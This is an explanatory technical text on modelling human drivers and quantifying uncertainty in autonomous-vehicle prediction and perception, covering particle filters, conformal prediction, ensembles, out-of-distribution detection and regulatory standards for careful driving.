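*Hierarchical Learned Risk-Aware Planning Framework for Human Driving Modeling* (Ludlow, Lyu and Dolan, 2024) uses a predictor of this type. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step, summarises the recent movement of each nearby vehicle. Further layers combine the summaries on a grid, so the position of one vehicle can affect the forecast for another. The predictor outputs six trajectories per vehicle, one for each combination of lane choice (change left, keep lane or change right) and speed choice (hold speed or slow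 down).

The planner then calculates the risk at points along the road for each future moment. Each predicted vehicle adds risk around its position, in proportion to the probability of its predicted trajectory, and fast vehicles add risk over a larger area. If a neighbouring vehicle has a 5% chance of moving into the planned lane, that manoeuvre adds a twentieth of the risk it would add if it were certain. The planner looks for the path with the lowest total risk but excludes points above a fixed maximum, so low risk elsewhere on a path cannot offset one very dangerous moment. Raising the maximum makes the simulated driver bolder.

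These probabilities are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that events given a 5% probability happen about 5% of the time. The list of six manoeuvres can also be incomplete. A car that reverses along the hard shoulder to reach a missed exit fits none of them, however much data the network was trained on, so it is a case of ontological uncertainty.

### Fitting the rules to one driver

Formulas are easy to interpret, but one set of parameters cannot describe both a hurried driver and a cautious one. In *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Data-Driven Approach to Driver Modeling through Particle Filtering*, Bhattacharyya, Jung and colleagues (2021) keep the Intelligent Driver Model but estimate its parameters separately for each driver. They also let the acceleration vary randomly around the model's value, since the same person does not always react identically. On motorways, they estimate the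 desired speed and the size of this variation, and leave the other parameters at default values.

The method, a particle filter, represents what is known about a driver by a collection of candidate parameter sets, called particles:

1. Spread the particles evenly over the plausible values.
2. Use each particle to predict where the car will be one time step later.
3. Observe where the car actually is, and give each particle a weight according to how probable it made that position.
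4. Draw a new collection in which heavily weighted particles appear more often, add a little noise so that they do not all become identical, and go back to step 2.

If two particles make predictions with a standard deviation of 20 cm, and one is off by 10 cm and the other by 30 cm, the more accurate one receives e¹ ≈ 2.7 times the weight. After a few seconds of observing a hurried driver, most of the particles for that driver have a high desired speed.

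Bhattacharyya and colleagues compared the resulting model with others in 15 scenes from US 101, a busy American highway, and 15 from highD. Each scene had 20 cars and lasted five seconds. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) position error at the end of a scene and the total number of collisions between simulated cars.

| Model | Error, US 101 | Collisions, US 101 | Error, highD | Collisions, highD |
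|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model, particle filter | 5.90 m | 0 | 8.02 m | 0 |
| Same, default parameters | 27.78 m | 0 | 18.30 m | 0 |
| Same, one fit for all drivers | 7.34 m | 0 | 35.13 m | 0 |
| Generative adversarial imitation learning | 10.42 m | 53 | 13.63 m | 15 |
| Constant speed | 6.24 m | 113 | 2.42 m | 0 |

Fitting one set of parameters to all drivers shows why individual parameters help. The fitted desired speed is 17.8 m/s (64 km/h), which works in congestion but is far too slow for a German motorway. The neural network trained by adversarial imitation learning was more accurate than the default formula on both roads, but the cars it controlled collided.

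As the bottom row shows, assuming that every car keeps its speed gave less than a third of the particle filter's error on highD. Traffic there flowed freely, and the researchers suspect that their default values for the minimum gap and the time gap caused the filter's larger error. On US 101, constant speed was nearly as accurate as the particle filter, but it produced 113 collisions because the cars did not react to one another. The filter took 30 seconds to process five seconds of traffic with 20 cars, although the researchers consider the method suitable for real-time simulation.

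They also tested it on merging motorway lanes, using a version of the formula with a parameter for how readily a driver lets others in. The fitted version had no collisions. The ordinary Intelligent Driver Model did, because it reacts only to the car ahead in its own lane, so the description "collision-free" does not apply to merging. Twenty-one people each watched ten videos and judged whether the driving was real or simulated. They were right about 56% of the time, little better than guessing. However, people may find a scene convincing even if its dangerous moments are much too rare.

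### Rare behaviour in the highD study

Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021) study those rare moments in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*. Many planners draw a region around each predicted trajectory that should contain the other car with probability 1 − δ, and stay out of that region. If δ is the chance of a safety violation in each 10-second period, δ = 0.001 means one violation about every three hours. Cheng et al. estimate that δ is below 10⁻⁷ for human drivers and argue that automated vehicles need 10⁻⁸, or one violation in about 32 years of continuous driving. Nearly all the methods they reviewed used 0.001 or more.

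They tested the common ways of drawing such regions on highD under favorable conditions. Each method received the first two seconds of a car's movement and had to predict the next eight. For every test case, the training data contained cars in nearly the same situation, whose paths had stayed within two feet (60 cm) of the test car's during those first two seconds, so no input was out of distribution. The methods also received the lane the driver was heading for, which a real vehicle would not know. The region had to be right for only two seconds, after which a planner could make a new prediction.

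A Gaussian, the bell curve that most neural predictors use for their uncertainty, was adequate down to about δ = 0.01. Below that, the number of cars outside the region differed greatly from the forecast. Mixtures of two, three or four Gaussians did no better at low δ. The regions also became impractically large. Because a few drivers swerve unexpectedly, the region around a car at five standard deviations extended into the neighbouring lanes and left other vehicles little room to drive alongside.

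Quantile regression does not assume a bell curve and instead fits the region directly to the data, so that a fraction δ of the recorded trajectories lies outside. It did much better than the Gaussian for δ above 0.1, but deteriorated quickly below that because hardly any recorded trajectories lie outside a region with a small δ. A one-in-a-million event appears on average once in a million trajectories, and estimating its probability takes many more. The researchers found that the data required grew in proportion to 1/δ, in line with a theoretical lower bound. Reducing δ from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ would then take 10,000 times as much data. They projected needing trillions of kilometres of recordings, comparable to the roughly 5 trillion kilometres that all cars and trucks in the United States covered in 2018.

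The result at 10⁻⁸ is an extrapolation, because highD has about 110,000 trajectories, too few to measure how often a one-in-100-million event occurs. But the failures at larger values of δ were measured, and nothing suggests that the methods improve at smaller values. A stronger objection to the target is that a car that leaves its predicted region does not necessarily hit anyone, so a vehicle could have fewer than one collision in 10⁸ periods even if its predictor is wrong more often than that. The acceptable error rate depends on what the planner does when a prediction fails.

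Redundancy is the usual way to reach very low failure rates with imperfect parts. If a camera and a radar each miss an object once in 10,000 cases, independently of each other, both miss it once in 100 million. Cheng and colleagues point out that redundancy does not work for predicting human behaviour, because all predictors fail together when a driver does something very unusual. They propose to combine learned predictions with assumptions about what drivers will not do, such as pretending to yield to a merging car and then speeding up to hit it. These assumptions replace probabilities that nobody can estimate. People can inspect the assumptions, but some drivers will violate them.

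### Realistic models and useful models

A simulator for training a driving policy also needs a model of human drivers, and developers usually choose the one that most resembles recorded traffic. Jiang and colleagues, at Monash University, tested whether this is the right criterion. They fitted eight models to the highD dataset. Three combined MOBIL with a car-following formula, which in one case was the Intelligent Driver Model. Three were neural networks trained on recorded driving, and two chose their accelerations at random. They used reinforcement learning to train a separate policy in traffic from each model on a simulated three-lane motorway. They then refitted the models on recordings they had set aside and tested every policy in traffic from all eight.

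The simplest neural network, a behavioural cloning model, scored best on the measures of realism because its speeds, accelerations and gaps matched the statistics of real traffic more closely than any other model's. But in the simulations it had a crash rate of 63% and often left the road, while cars following the formulas almost never crashed.

The researchers judged each measure of realism by how well a policy performed when trained with the model that the measure selected. They reported this as regret, which is 0 if the measure selects the best model for training and 1 if it selects the worst. The average difference in speeds, accelerations and gaps had a regret of 0.00 on the motorway, so the crash-prone cloned drivers were in effect the best models to train with. The equivalent measure had a regret of 1.00 in a second task, in which a simulated robot hand takes an object from a person.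 Another common measure, the Fréchet distance, had a regret between 0.00 and 0.85 on the motorway, depending on the size of the network used to summarise the trajectories. None of the measures was reliable across both tasks.

Training a policy in the same kind of traffic it was tested in was not always best either. When tested in traffic following the Intelligent Driver Model, the policy trained in that traffic earned an average reward of 26.9, and five policies trained with other models earned more. Jiang and colleagues suspect that difficult traffic teaches a policy to cope with surprises. Difficulty alone was not enough, since policies trained among the randomly moving cars did poorly.

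The overall scores favour policies that can handle erratic traffic, because five of the eight test models crash often. This does not explain the result with the Intelligent Driver Model, where the test traffic was orderly. The experiment shows that resemblance to recorded driving is a poor guide to choosing training traffic. But the test drivers were all simulated, and the policies chose among only five actions, such as changing lane or slowing down, so the experiment cannot show which policy would do best among human drivers.

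### The competent and careful driver

Regulators compare automated systems with a good driver rather than an average one, because average human driving includes drunk, tired and distracted people. UN Regulation No. 157, which took effect in 2021, applies to Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. It originally allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h in January 2023. Under the regulation, the system must not cause reasonably foreseeable collisions that a "competent and careful human driver" could prevent.

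For a slower car that cuts in, the regulation turns this into a formula. The system has to avoid a collision if the time to collision, when the other car has clearly entered the lane, is longer than

v_rel / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v_rel is the difference in speed. The fraction is the time margin needed to lose that difference by braking at 6 m/s², and 0.35 s allows for the delay before braking. If the automated car is doing 60 km/h and the other 40 km/h, v_rel is 5.6 m/s and the limit is 0.46 + 0.35 = 0.81 s, or a gap of about 4.5 m. The requirement assumes that the other car holds its speed and that its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 s beforehand. The regulation's guidance also describes a driver who takes 0.4 s to perceive the risk and another 0.75 s to start braking, and who then brakes at up to 0.774 g.

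Such a formula is easy to test, but it covers only the reaction to a car that is already cutting in. Many careful drivers would leave more room earlier if they saw a queue in the next lane and expected someone to pull out of it. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations scheduled a broader regulation on automated driving systems for adoption in June 2026.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles under which automated vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", but it gives no such formula for this standard. The wording resembles the existing test for careless driving, which courts apply to the circumstances of each case, so the standard can cover anticipation as well as reactions. But a developer cannot calculate in advance whether a system meets it. In 2025 the government planned to bring the whole Act into effect in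 the second half of 2027, with pilot services from spring 2026.

### NIEON and the Santa Monica collision

Waymo's reference driver, NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict"), represents a sober driver who never looks away from the developing danger. The model estimates when such a driver would realise that another road user was behaving unexpectedly, and when and how hard the driver would then brake or swerve. In 2022 Waymo applied it to reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. When the simulated driver had to respond to someone else's mistake, NIEON avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's system avoided 75%. These simulations, which are Waymo's own, compare responses to individual conflicts, unlike fleet crash statistics, which compare how often crashes happen.

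On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo robotaxi hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before the impact, and that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph (23 km/h). A car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph.

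This claim concerns roughly the last second before impact. Braking at 8 m/s², a car slows from 17 to 6 mph in about 3.2 m and from 17 to 14 mph in about 1.2 m. Starting to brake about a quarter of a second earlier would provide the extra 2 m, which is a plausible advantage for a computer. Waymo's statement gave the 14 mph figure without the calculation behind it, so outsiders could not check the model's assumption about how early a human would see the child.

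Critics mainly dispute the assumed approach speed. The simulated human approaches at the same 17 mph as the robotaxi, but a careful driver might have been going more slowly past a school with children about and cars double-parked. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the robotaxi had been cautious enough in those circumstances. Under the same rough assumptions, a car approaching at 12 mph (19 km/h) would have stopped before reaching the child, even with the slower human reaction. Even if Waymo's comparison is correct, it doesn't show whether the robotaxi should have been going 17 mph, because the model starts when the conflict begins and takes the approach speed as given.

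## Estimating what a network does not know

A neural network can be wrong about an input unlike anything in its training data and still assign its answer a probability close to 1. A planner that takes this probability at face value has no reason to slow down. At the junction with dark signals, suppose the signal classifier has only the states red, amber and green. Its last layer computes a score a for each state, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

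v_c = exp(a_c) / Σ exp(a_j)

With scores of 5, 1 and 0, the first state gets a probability of 97.6%. The three probabilities always add up to 100%, so the output can't indicate that none of the three states applies. Training also pushes the highest probability up. As Aravantinos and Schlicht explain, the labels assign all the probability to the correct class, so a network lowers its loss by making its outputs more extreme.

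For inputs very far from the training data, the overconfidence follows from the mathematics. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. If one keeps scaling up an input, the units eventually stop switching on or off, and the whole network becomes a single affine function, a fixed multiple of the input plus a constant. The gaps between the class scores then grow roughly in proportion to the distance. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives the higher-scoring class a probability of 88%, a gap of 6 gives 99.8% and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%.

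*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that a camera image cannot become arbitrarily large, because its brightness values have a maximum. The theorem therefore does not settle what happens with a photograph of a strange object. Hein and colleagues trained image networks to be less confident far from the data, and *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds a class whose probability dominates there. Neither remedy is aimed at a dark traffic signal, which looks much like a working one.

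### Calibration

If a network is calibrated, nine in ten of the objects it labels "pedestrian" with a probability of 0.9 are pedestrians. The usual measure of calibration, the expected calibration error, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across outputs grouped by confidence. If 850 of 1,000 outputs with confidence 0.9 are correct, and 600 of 1,000 with confidence 0.6, the gaps are 0.05 and 0, so the error is 0.025.

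Temperature scaling is a simple correction. Developers divide all scores by a number T before applying the softmax function. They choose T on held-out data. With T = 2, the scores 5, 1 and 0 become 2.5, 0.5 and 0, and the top probability falls from 97.6% to 82%. The ranking of the classes stays the same, so the network makes the same number of mistakes.

*Machine Learning Methods for Enhanced Reliable Perception of Autonomous Systems* (Henne, Gansloser and colleagues), a white paper from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, calls temperature scaling a significant improvement but not a reliable solution. The method calibrates a network to a particular dataset, and the calibration no longer holds for inputs that differ too much from that data. Calibration also doesn't show how reliable an individual prediction is. If 3% of images contain a pedestrian, a network that outputs 3% for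 every image is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling which images contain one. Uncertainty estimates are also difficult to test, because recordings rarely come with labels for the correct uncertainty. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022) notes that developers can usually only compare the estimates with the errors the model happened to make.

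### Ensembles and dropout

One way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to compare the answers of equally good models. To build an ensemble, developers train several networks on the same data from different random starting weights. The trained networks agree where the data largely determine the output, but may disagree elsewhere. The average of their outputs is the prediction, and the spread is a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

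Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar spread of outputs from one network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, which keeps the network from relying too much on any of them. If dropout stays on when the network is in use, repeated runs on the same image give different outputs. Henne and colleagues describe the result as an ensemble whose members share weights.

Entropy separates the two kinds of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no question with probability p, it is

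H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and close to 0 when p is near 0 or 1. For K networks with outputs p₁ to p_K and average output p̄,

H(p̄) = (1/K) × Σ H(p_k) + disagreement

The average of the networks' own entropies is the aleatoric part. The disagreement, which statisticians call mutual information, is the epistemic part. Suppose four networks estimate whether a car on the left will stop:

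| Outputs of the four networks | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0 |

The average is 0.5 in each of the top two rows, so a planner that received only the average could not distinguish the two cases. When all four networks output 0.5, they all predict that the driver is equally likely to do either, and more training data would probably not help. When two output 0.99 and two output 0.01, each gives one outcome almost all the probability, and at least two are badly wrong. Training on more examples of such situations could resolve the disagreement.

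The bottom row shows the method's weakness. Four networks that agree may all be right, or they may have learned the same mistake from the same data. If all four have only the classes red, amber and green, none can output "off" for an unlit traffic light, and they may well agree on a colour instead. Disagreement therefore indicates a lack of knowledge more reliably than agreement indicates knowledge.

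For distances and speeds, variances take the place of entropies. If two networks put a car at 20 m and 24 m, each with a standard deviation of 1 m, the aleatoric variance is 1 m², the epistemic variance is 4 m² and the total is 5 m². Each network learns its own variance σ² from a loss that Lee, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Ensemble Bayesian Decision Making with Redundant Deep Perceptual Control Policies*, write as

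L = error² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

A larger σ² reduces the squared-error term in the loss but increases the logarithmic term, and the loss is lowest when σ² equals the squared error. The network therefore learns to output a large variance for the kinds of input on which it made large errors in training. On an unfamiliar input, however, σ² can be as wrong as the prediction, because both are outputs of the same network.

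Training and running five networks takes about five times as much computation as one. Dropout needs only one training run but many passes per image. In tests on medical images, *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) found little benefit beyond 20 to 30 passes. If a pass takes 20 milliseconds, 20 passes in sequence take 0.4 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 5.6 metres. Running the passes in parallel saves time but needs more hardware. In the same tests, dropout tended to mark large areas as somewhat uncertain instead of pinpointing errors, and how well it worked depended on where in the network the dropout layers were.

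*VOLTA* (2026) summarises earlier comparisons, which mostly favoured ensembles, especially on out-of-distribution inputs. A recent exception is *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026), in which a network predicts how a bumper beam deforms. An ensemble of ten understated its uncertainty by more than a factor of two, while dropout, which needed a tenth as much training, did not. The ensemble's predictions were still more accurate, so the more accurate method does not always give better uncertainty estimates.

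In *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction*, Chugh and Dorn (2026) compared both methods on the highD motorway recordings. Their network uses three seconds of traffic data to predict a car's position over the next five seconds.

| | Single network | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average position error | 0.56 m | 0.54 m | 0.44 m |
| Position error after 5 s | 1.76 m | 1.79 m | 1.49 m |
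| Calibration error | – | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Correlation of uncertainty with error | – | 0.34 | 0.33 |

The ensemble was more accurate and somewhat better calibrated. But a correlation of about 0.33 between estimated uncertainty and error means the uncertainty accounts for only about a ninth of the variation in the errors. The estimated uncertainty was often low for poor forecasts and high for good ones. The test cases also came from the same recordings as the training data, so they do not test how well either method works in unfamiliar traffic.

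Uncertainty estimates can also make open-loop tests more informative. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) weights a policy's errors on recordings by the network's uncertainty at each moment. This measure correlated with driving performance at 0.69 when the weights came from dropout and 0.80 when they came from an ensemble.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection tests directly whether an input resembles the training data. A density-based detector learns how common each kind of input is and flags those with a low estimated density. It works on features, the lists of numbers a network computes from parts of an image, because densities of raw pixels are hard to learn.

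In Delić, Runtas and colleagues (2026), in *SAFe*, the features come from two large vision networks that learned from unlabelled images. For each of 19 classes in a dataset of city streets, such as road, car or person, the method learns the density p(z|y) of a feature vector z in class y. It uses a normalising flow, an invertible network that transforms the features into a bell curve, where the density is easy to calculate. The density of z is then the average over the classes, weighted by how common they are:

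p(z) = Σ p(z|y) × P(y)

A sofa on the road matches none of the classes well, so p(z) is low and the sofa gets a high anomaly score.

Researchers usually set the alarm threshold so that a detector finds 95% of the anomalous pixels, then report the share of ordinary pixels that it wrongly flags. For *SAFe*, this share was 0.04% on a benchmark of small obstacles on the road and 4.1% on one with larger anomalies anywhere in the scene. On a third, PANIC, it was 23.4%, although the best earlier method in the comparison had 35.3%. A good score on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to performance on others. Other recent detectors also have low rates on some benchmarks. *OoDDINO* (2025) has 0.06% on Lost & Found, which contains small objects on the road, and *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) has 2.89% on the benchmark of larger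 anomalies. At a rate of 4.1%, a detector would wrongly flag more than 80,000 pixels in an image of two million, though these pixels would usually be clustered together.

Delić and colleagues reduce false alarms with a second model that outlines objects in the image. In one step, this model finds the road, pavement, terrain, vegetation and sky, and the method sets the anomaly score in those regions to the lowest value in the image. This removes false alarms caused by drawings on the road surface, for example. But if the second model mistakes a flat obstacle for road, the obstacle disappears from the anomaly map. This may partly explain why the complete refinement raised the false-positive rate on Lost & Found from 2.5% to 11.0%, even though a broader measure of accuracy improved.

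The method takes 7.7 seconds per image on a workstation graphics card, and the outlines account for three quarters of that time. A car at 50 km/h travels 107 metres in 7.7 seconds. Faster detectors exist. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports about eight images a second, or one every 1.7 metres at the same speed.

Speed does not help with situations in which every object is familiar. A car driving the wrong way looks like any other car, and a dark signal looks like a signal. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore monitor the forecasts instead of the images. Their method builds on CUSUM, a long-established technique that adds up unusually large errors:

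S_new = max(0, S_old + error − allowance)

If forecasts are normally off by 0.3 m and the allowance is 0.5 m, S stays at or near zero. If the traffic changes and the errors rise to 1.1 m, each reading adds 0.6 m, and S reaches an alarm threshold of 3 m after five readings. A threshold of 6 m would cause fewer false alarms but take ten readings to reach. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) treats this trade-off as the central design choice, with developers setting a tolerable false-alarm rate and looking for the detector with the shortest delay.

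Guo and Su found that errors switch between low and high levels as the driving context changes, so they adapt the threshold to the current level. On large sets of recordings, this reduced delays and false alarms. Some delay is unavoidable because an error can be measured only after the other car has moved.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns any forecast into a region with a guaranteed error rate, without assuming a bell curve or a good network. The common "split" version works as follows:

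1. Set aside n calibration cases that the network did not train on.
2. Calculate a score for each, such as the distance between the predicted and the actual position.
3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest, where k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and α is the error rate one is willing to accept.
4. Draw a region with this radius around each new forecast.

A new case falls inside its region with a probability of at least 1 − α. This guarantee assumes only exchangeability, which means that every order of the n calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to n + 1, so its chance of being among the k smallest is at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α.

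Chugh and Dorn used 685 calibration cases and an α of 5%, so k is 652. They measured the scores in units of the predicted uncertainty, which makes the regions larger where the network is less certain. In the test, 95.4% of positions lay inside the ensemble's regions and 95.7% inside the dropout regions, close to the intended 95%. The ensemble's regions were about a fifth narrower than the dropout regions. However, the guarantee applies to each moment separately. A car could be outside its region at one second in 5% of cases and at two seconds in a different 5%. Across five moments, the guarantee therefore allows at least one error in up to 25% of cases.

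Very low error rates need very many calibration cases. The region is useful only if k is at most n, because there is no larger score to take and the region would have to be infinite. Rearranging (n + 1)(1 − α) ≤ n gives

n ≥ 1/α − 1

An α of 5% needs at least 19 cases, 0.1% needs 999 and 10⁻⁸ needs 99,999,999. The 685 cases above could support an α of 0.15% at best. With the minimum number of cases, the radius is the worst score in the set, which may make the region too large to drive around. Developers would need about 100 million ten-second periods for the 10⁻⁸ target from the highD study. A large fleet could record that many, but successive periods of one drive resemble one another, so they would provide fewer than 100 million independent cases.

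The guarantee is also an average over all cases. Suppose 99% of the cases are ordinary lane-keeping and 1% are sudden cut-ins. If the regions contain 96% of the lane-keeping cars and none of the cut-ins, the overall coverage is 0.99 × 96%, or just over 95%. This satisfies a 95% guarantee even though the regions miss every cut-in, where coverage matters most.

The assumption of exchangeability often fails in use, as *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) give the example of a self-driving vehicle among people whose behaviour varies with traffic density, visibility and social norms. A prediction region calibrated in summer traffic has no coverage guarantee in snow. The vehicle can also cause the shift itself. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026)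 shows that new safety margins change how the controlled agents behave, which changes the distribution of future scores. For example, if a car starts leaving larger gaps, other drivers may cut in more often.

One remedy, used in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026), is to give more weight to the calibration cases that resemble current conditions. If snow is ten times as common in use as in the calibration set, each snowy case counts ten times as much. This cannot work when the calibration set contains no snow. Conformal prediction is therefore well suited to correcting a badly calibrated forecast in familiar traffic but offers little protection in unfamiliar traffic.

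### Virtual sensors

A planner needs some quantities that no sensor measures directly. A virtual sensor is a formula or network that infers such a quantity from other measurements, for example the grip of the road from wheel slip, temperature and wiper activity. At 50 km/h, a car under full braking stops in about 12 metres if the friction coefficient is 0.8, which is typical of dry asphalt, and in about 33 metres if it is 0.3. If a network that estimates friction was trained without data from ice, its estimates on ice are out of distribution, and every braking distance the planner derives from them may be wrong.

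The error enters the rest of the system through the state estimate, which is the vehicle's continuously updated estimate of its own position, speed and heading. A filter combines measurements and weights each by one divided by its variance. Suppose a virtual sensor derives the car's speed from the rotation of its wheels, with a stated standard deviation of 0.1 m/s, and an independent speed sensor has a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s. The weights are 100 and 25, so the virtual sensor gets 80% of the total weight. If the wheels slip and its value is off by 1 m/s, the combined speed is off by 0.8 m/s even if the other sensor is exactly right. The filter still reports a standard deviation of only 0.09 m/s, because it has no information about the slip.

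Filters also tend to assume that errors are independent. If a virtual sensor and a second input depend on the same camera, the filter counts the camera's evidence twice. If two estimates have the same error, with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s, combining them is no better than using one, but the filter would report a standard deviation of 0.14 m/s.

Chugh and Dorn's network predicts a car's acceleration and how fast it turns, and a simple model of vehicle motion uses these to calculate the path. Small errors in either quantity become large errors in position over time. A constant acceleration error of 0.2 m/s², for example, shifts the position by ½ × 0.2 × t², which is 0.1 m after one second and 2.5 m after five. To estimate the resulting uncertainty in position, Chugh and Dorn draw many random values of both quantities, calculate a path for each draw and measure how far the paths spread.

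If the acceleration error is drawn independently at each step, 25 times a second, the errors largely cancel, and the typical shift after five seconds is about 0.26 m, compared with 2.5 m for a constant error. Chugh and Dorn draw the aleatoric part this way, so it represents jitter better than it represents a lasting bias. A lasting bias shows up only if the ensemble members differ in it, or if it also occurs in the calibration cases and enlarges the conformal region. The same applies to virtual sensors, where a wrong tyre radius biases the speed in the same direction for the whole trip.

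### Using the estimate to drive

The simplest response to high uncertainty is to slow down. With gentle braking at 3 m/s², a car needs 32 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only 12 metres from 30 km/h. A slower car also collects more images before it reaches the place it is uncertain about, which often resolves the uncertainty. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of planners, describes systems that switch to cautious braking or rule-based lane keeping when confidence is low. It warns that emergency braking can cause rear-end collisions if it happens too often, and that confidence estimates can be poorly calibrated under distribution shift.

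A planner can also respond to where the uncertainty is. *SUPER-AD* (2025) gives its planner a top-down view of the road in which every pixel has an uncertainty value. The planner can then keep away from an uncertain area at the roadside without slowing down for the whole scene.

Robust Imitative Planning, from *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020), plans for the worst member of an ensemble. Each network k learned from human driving and can calculate how probable a trajectory y is, given the observations x. The planner chooses the trajectory whose lowest score is highest:

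best y = the y that maximises min over k of log q_k(y | x)

Suppose four networks score two options at the dark junction.

| Option | Scores of the four networks | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on at 50 km/h | −1, −1, −1, −9 | −3 | −9 |
| Slow down | −3, −3, −3, −4 | −3.25 | −4 |

Driving on has a slightly better average score than slowing down, because three networks rate it as normal. But its worst score is clearly worse, because one network rates it as very unlike human behaviour. In the paper's experiments, the method recovered from some distribution shifts, which an earlier ensemble method for avoiding catastrophic actions could not do. An adaptive version, AdaRIP, queries an expert when the ensemble's uncertainty is high and uses the answers to update its plans.

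The method cannot help if all the networks give the highest score to driving on. One badly trained network can also rule out a good trajectory, and each additional network makes that more likely. The scores measure how closely a trajectory resembles human driving, so every network may give a low score to an unusual swerve that avoids a crash. Other researchers use disagreement within an ensemble during training to penalise actions whose outcome the networks cannot predict.

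Lee and colleagues used uncertainty to choose between sensors. They fitted a one-fifth-scale car with three dropout networks, one for each of two cameras and one for satellite positioning. At each moment, the network with the lowest total variance steered. They did not average the networks' outputs because averaging can steer the car straight at an obstacle, a problem also seen in behavioural cloning. Each network could drive the oval track alone but crashed when its input contained unforeseen noise, whereas the combined system kept driving even when several sensors failed. The method relies on a faulty sensor producing high variance, so a network that is confidently wrong could still be chosen to steer.

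### What a driving agent does with the information

All these designs assume that a planner drives better if it has an estimate of its own uncertainty. *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues, 2025) tested this in the simulator CARLA. An agent had to drive 150 metres along a straight road as fast as possible without hitting anything. It could only accelerate or brake, and two cars in front of it braked from time to time. The agent was given a coarse view of the road from above, and the researchers sometimes removed the nearest car ahead, both cars ahead, the car behind, or all of them from this view.

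The researchers trained three agents by reinforcement learning for two million time steps each. The first had a correct view during training. In the second agent's view, cars disappeared and reappeared without warning. The third had the same errors in its view but also received a signal that identified exactly which cars were missing, though not where they were. They then tested each agent on 60 drives per condition.

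| | Correct view in training | Errors, no warning | Errors, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives finished, changing errors | 0% | 58% | 33% |
| Drives finished, correct view | 85% | 70% | 60% |
| Time spent braking, changing errors | 22% | 70% | 57% |
| Average gap to the car ahead, changing errors | 22.7 m | 38.4 m | 29.4 m |

The agent that had trained with a correct view always hit the car ahead when that car was missing from its view. The agent without a warning became cautious everywhere. The agent with a warning closed up when the signal indicated a correct view and gradually fell back when a car ahead was missing from its view. With changing errors, it covered about a third more distance per time step than the agent without a warning. Grabowsky and colleagues conclude that the information helps an agent adapt and generally do its task faster.

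But the informed agent finished only 20 of its 60 drives with changing errors, compared with 35 for the uninformed one. Its drives took less time partly because more of them ended early. It also collected 16% less of the reward used in training, so its speed brought no net benefit by that measure. It may have reacted too slowly when the signal changed, a delay visible in the example drive the researchers describe. The difference may also be due to chance, because the results come from one selected agent per condition.

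The warning in this experiment was always right, but no real estimator is. The result shows that even perfect uncertainty information doesn't make an agent safer unless the agent learns to use it well. It does not show that the information is harmful. A hand-written rule, such as keeping a larger gap whenever the view ahead is doubtful, would at least make the intended use explicit.

### Why most alarms are false

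Aravantinos and Schlicht note that safety engineering treats a fault as either present or absent, so a continuous uncertainty estimate is useful only with a threshold. The threshold determines how many faults the monitor detects (its diagnostic coverage) and how many false alarms it raises.

Suppose a certain hazard is present in one of every 100,000 seconds of driving, or about once in 28 hours. A monitor checks the scene every second, detects 95% of the hazards and raises a false alarm in 1% of ordinary seconds. In 10 million seconds, there are 100 hazardous seconds, of which it detects 95. It also raises 99,999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,050 is real. The general formula, for a hazard rate r, a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f, is

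share of real alarms = rd / (rd + f(1 − r))

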